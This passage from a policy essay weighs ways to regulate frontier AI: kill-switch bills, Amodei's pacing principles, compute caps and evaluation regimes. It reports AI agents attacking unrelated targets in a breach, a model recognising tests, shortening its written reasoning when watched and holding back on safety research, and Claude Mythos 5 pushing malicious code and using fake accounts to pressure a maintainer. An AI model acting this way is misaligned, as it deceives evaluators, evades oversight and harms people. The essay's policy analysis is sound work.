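Another bill shows how easily a rule based on incidents can leave out cases it should cover. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of powerful systems. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that it covers only systems offered to outside customers and excludes incidents during structured testing. The breach began in a test of an unreleased model. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast,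 covers internal use and counts any loss of control over a frontier model as a serious incident.

### Slowing down without stopping

Amodei wants the law to slow AI down without limiting the size of training runs. His two reasons for a slowdown, given in September 2026, were that AI was beginning to speed up its own development and that a group of AI agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task during the breach at Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with the same faults could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

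His second essay, published on 30 November, proposes five principles for legislation. As Lifland quotes them, companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access. For 60 to 90 days, companies could not use a new model significantly more capable than earlier ones to help develop its successors. According to Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, the fifth principle would bar companies from training or releasing increasingly capable systems without meeting matching safety standards.

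The government could block a model's release, training run or internal use by a company if it posed an unacceptable risk to the public. In June, *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models* (Turan, 2026) reported that Amodei wanted AI regulation modelled on aviation safety. But aircraft inspectors can learn from decades of crashes and test flights, while AI evaluators have only a few years of experience, and the models they evaluate change every few months.

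The waiting period is the part most like a purpose-blind rule, because nobody has to find that a model is dangerous or ask what it is for. A mistake would delay a company's use of the model for research by only two or three months. Officials would still have to decide when a model was "significantly" more capable, and a company might split a large improvement into several small ones, each just short of the limit.

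It would also be difficult to enforce from outside. *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, an opinion article in The New Indian Express, argues that satellites could count the missiles limited by Cold War treaties, but nothing can measure the speed of self-improvement. That is why Amodei's evaluators matter. In The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he says they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company was following its stated practices. But thezvi, a blogger who supports the idea, says laboratories have not given evaluators the full access that employees have, partly to protect trade secrets.

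Amodei rejects a pause because he believes that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, that the benefits of AI are great, and that developers can build it safely. He thinks the risk depends on how carefully developers work, and that good choices could make it very small. On this view, stopping careful developers could even increase the risk, because well-built AI may be among the best defences against badly built AI.

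Only the first reason depends on who joins the pause. As thezvi points out, it counts against an American pause that China ignores but has little force if both countries pause. thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included everybody, and complains that Amodei never explains why he thinks AI can be safe. The essay didn't satisfy politicians who want a ban either. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), Greg Casar responded by calling again for a ban on AI too powerful for people to control.

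The most specific criticism is that the delays are too short. Lifland's group used a model of AI progress to estimate what the delays would achieve, and its median estimates have wide uncertainty.

| Measure | Delay before AI can fully automate AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait, which Anthropic is trying | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

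The estimates for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous. Lifland thinks safety research needs many years, so even the longest delay in the table would be far too short. Even if each 90-day wait delayed progress by the full 90 days, it would take about 20 of them to delay progress by five years. A few extra months could still be valuable if people used them to fix known faults.

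Lifland would prefer a limit on how much compute each company can spend on AI research and development. Evaluators would then have to distinguish compute used for research from compute used to serve customers, but they would not have to decide whether each new model was safe. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, argue for preparing the option now and choosing measures that would have few downsides if the risks prove overblown. Monitoring tools and trained evaluators fit that description, and a government would need them under almost any of these rules.

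### What tests can and cannot establish

Evaluations have revealed dangers, such as the hacking ability that led OpenAI to hold back some of GPT-6 Astra's training. Outsiders have also corrected a developer's account of itself. In November 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic's risk report had understated how much the company's research was speeding up, but the report could have been misleading readers since August.

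METR could find this because Anthropic gave it internal data. Without such access, a risk report contains only what the company chooses to put in it. Brittney Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes Amodei's admission that at Anthropic "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". thezvi adds that any company could game such reports. He also notes that Anthropic already has a safety framework written for a Californian law alongside the policy it uses itself.

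Models can also mislead their evaluators. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) reports that Astra could tell it was in a test about half the time. When researchers told it that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote much less. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. An evaluator with the power to block the release would at least have had to say whether that doubt was reason enough to block it.

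The UK AI Security Institute found a similar problem when it studied one of its own tests in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). In July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. When the institute replayed the scenario with other Claude models, newer ones attacked less often, but they also wrote more often that they were being tested. The results cannot fully show whether the newer models are better behaved or merely better at noticing tests.

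Asking a model about its behaviour wasn't very informative either. When asked separately, Mythos 5 often described such an attack as harmful, but telling it during the replay that the target was a real person unconnected to the test did not make it attack less.

A model that passes 1,000 tests without a failure could still have a true failure rate of about 0.3%. If it recognised half of the tests and behaved well in them for that reason, only the other 500 count, and the rate could be about 0.6%. Evaluators can make up for that by running twice as many tests. The problem is harder to fix if the model recognises nearly all the tests of one serious danger, such as an elaborate scenario in which it could escape, because no number of ordinary tests would reveal how it behaves in that situation.

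The error can also change which rule is best. In the earlier example, officials caught 90% of the dangerous runs, and banning every run was better than reviewing each one only if a dangerous run did more than about 9,000 times as much harm as a harmless run did good. If dangerous models recognised half of the tests and passed them, officials would catch only 45% of the dangerous runs, and the threshold would fall to about 1,600 times.

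Tests are more reliable when they find a dangerous ability than when they don't. A model that breaks into a well-protected computer during a test has shown that it can. If it fails, it may lack the skill, or it may be holding back, as Astra did on some safety research. Evaluations therefore provide much better evidence for an order to stop a dangerous model than for a licence certifying that a model is safe. Amodei wants the first risk assessment before training, when evaluators can't yet test the model and can only extrapolate from smaller and older ones.

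### Helping protective technologies get ahead

Another approach is to change the order in which technologies arrive. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed slowing dangerous technologies, especially ones that threaten human survival, and speeding up those that protect against them. *Differential Technology Development* (Sandbrink and colleagues, 2022) developed this into a policy principle. It distinguishes technologies that make a risky one safer, technologies that defend against it, and less dangerous substitutes, such as wind and solar power for coal.

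A government might pay for better monitoring of AI agents, or for software that finds and fixes security flaws before attackers can use them. It might also favour narrow medical models over general-purpose ones, and delay research that mainly helps AI improve itself. Officials would have to distinguish technologies that protect people from those that endanger them, which a blanket ban is meant to make unnecessary. Sandbrink and colleagues accept that the approach works only if people can foresee a technology's effects and change its timing, and they think both are sometimes possible.

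It can be hard to judge whether a model is beneficial or harmful. A model that finds security flaws for companies to repair can also find them for thieves. The government might do better to control who gets such a model first, for instance by letting the companies that maintain important software use it for two months before anyone else. Officials would then have to judge the users as well as the technology.

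However, officials can reasonably act on much weaker evidence when they use such judgements to fund research than when they use them to forbid it, because funding a defence that doesn't work loses the grant money, while a ban could deprive patients of a cure. A government could also combine this approach with a cap, using the delay to build up defences and leaving alone narrow models below the limit.

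### Comparing the mistakes

The table compares two caps with the alternatives. The entries are judgements, and several depend on rules that nobody has written yet.

| Approach | Dangerous work it might allow | Useful work it might stop | Cost to run | Ease of enforcement | Where companies would lobby |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 10^24 FLOP | Small biology models; small general-purpose models as methods improve | Some large scientific models and most new general-purpose ones | High, with inspectors at many small sites | Hard, because small groups of chips can break it | The number and the exceptions |
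| Cap of 10^27 FLOP | Anything up to the size of today's largest models | Larger successors to today's best models | Moderate | Easier, because a violation takes thousands of chips | The number |
| EU threshold | Models kept inside a company | Little | Fairly low | Easy to find most large models, harder to check the quality of their tests | Individual assessments by the Commission |
| FRONTIER Act | Models below 10^26, and dangers nobody can yet show are imminent | Little, unless the Secretary orders a halt | Moderate, with companies paying for verifiers | Depends on verifiers' skill and access | The threshold, the verifiers and emergency orders |
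| Amodei's principles | Models whose dangers tests miss | Months of AI-assisted research, and any models wrongly blocked | High, with evaluators inside every leading company | Depends on evaluators' access | Safety standards and decisions to block |
| Differential technology development | Tools that look protective but also help attackers | Research that officials wrongly call dangerous | Moderate for grants, higher for restrictions | Easy for grants, hard for restrictions | Grants and the definition of "protective" |

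Lobbying could weaken any of these rules. Companies would fight hard over a single cap, but they would do it in public and against rivals who wanted a different figure. Case-by-case review gives them a new opportunity to lobby with every model, and the company involved usually cares more about the result than anyone else does. An official who blocks a finished model that cost $1 billion to train is likely to face much more pressure than one who refuses permission beforehand, because the company can point to the money it has already spent.

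### A high cap with review beneath it

A government could combine a cap with case-by-case review, as some proposals do by requiring licences for runs in a range below the cap. For example, it might forbid runs above 3 × 10^27 FLOP, about three times the largest known run, and review every run between 10^26 FLOP and that limit.

Suppose, to use invented numbers again, that one run in a hundred above the cap is dangerous, but only one in ten thousand below it. Officials who review each run catch 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly stop 10% of the harmless ones. Above the cap, a ban is better than review if a dangerous run does more than about 900 times as much harm as a harmless run does good. Below the cap, the threshold is about 90,000 times. For anyone whose estimate is between those two thresholds, banning runs above the cap and reviewing those below it is better than using either rule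 for all runs.

This works only if danger rises steeply with size. It does not help people who think even runs below the cap could end humanity, since their ratio may be far above 90,000. They would want a lower cap. But review is probably most reliable for models only slightly larger than ones researchers have already studied, and a cap keeps officials from having to judge anything much larger. It also limits how capable a mistakenly approved model can be.

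The review would be affordable. Epoch AI's median forecasts imply that, without a cap, developers will train nearly 60 models a year above 10^26 FLOP from the start of 2027 to the start of 2030. If each review occupied five people for a year, the agency would need about 300 reviewers. At $300,000 per person, each review would cost $1.5 million, while a run of 10^26 FLOP costs roughly $125 million at the 2024 rental price used earlier. The agency would find it harder to recruit 300 qualified reviewers than to pay them, and companies would object more to the delay than to the fee.

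Reviewers could partly avoid having to judge a model before it exists by deciding in stages. They could allow a run to begin based on how smaller models performed, test the partly trained model after a tenth of the planned compute, and examine the finished model before the company used it. Stopping at the first test would save 90% of the compute. But some abilities might appear only late in training, so passing an early test would not justify promising final approval.

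The government would need power to lower both limits as training became more efficient, a power the FRONTIER Act does not grant for its own threshold. It would also need a separate rule for small biology models, which are far below both limits. That rule could apply to any model, whatever its size, trained on the sequences of viruses on a list of dangerous ones. Inspectors could check the training data without asking what the developer meant to do with the model, but biologists would first have to decide which viruses to list.
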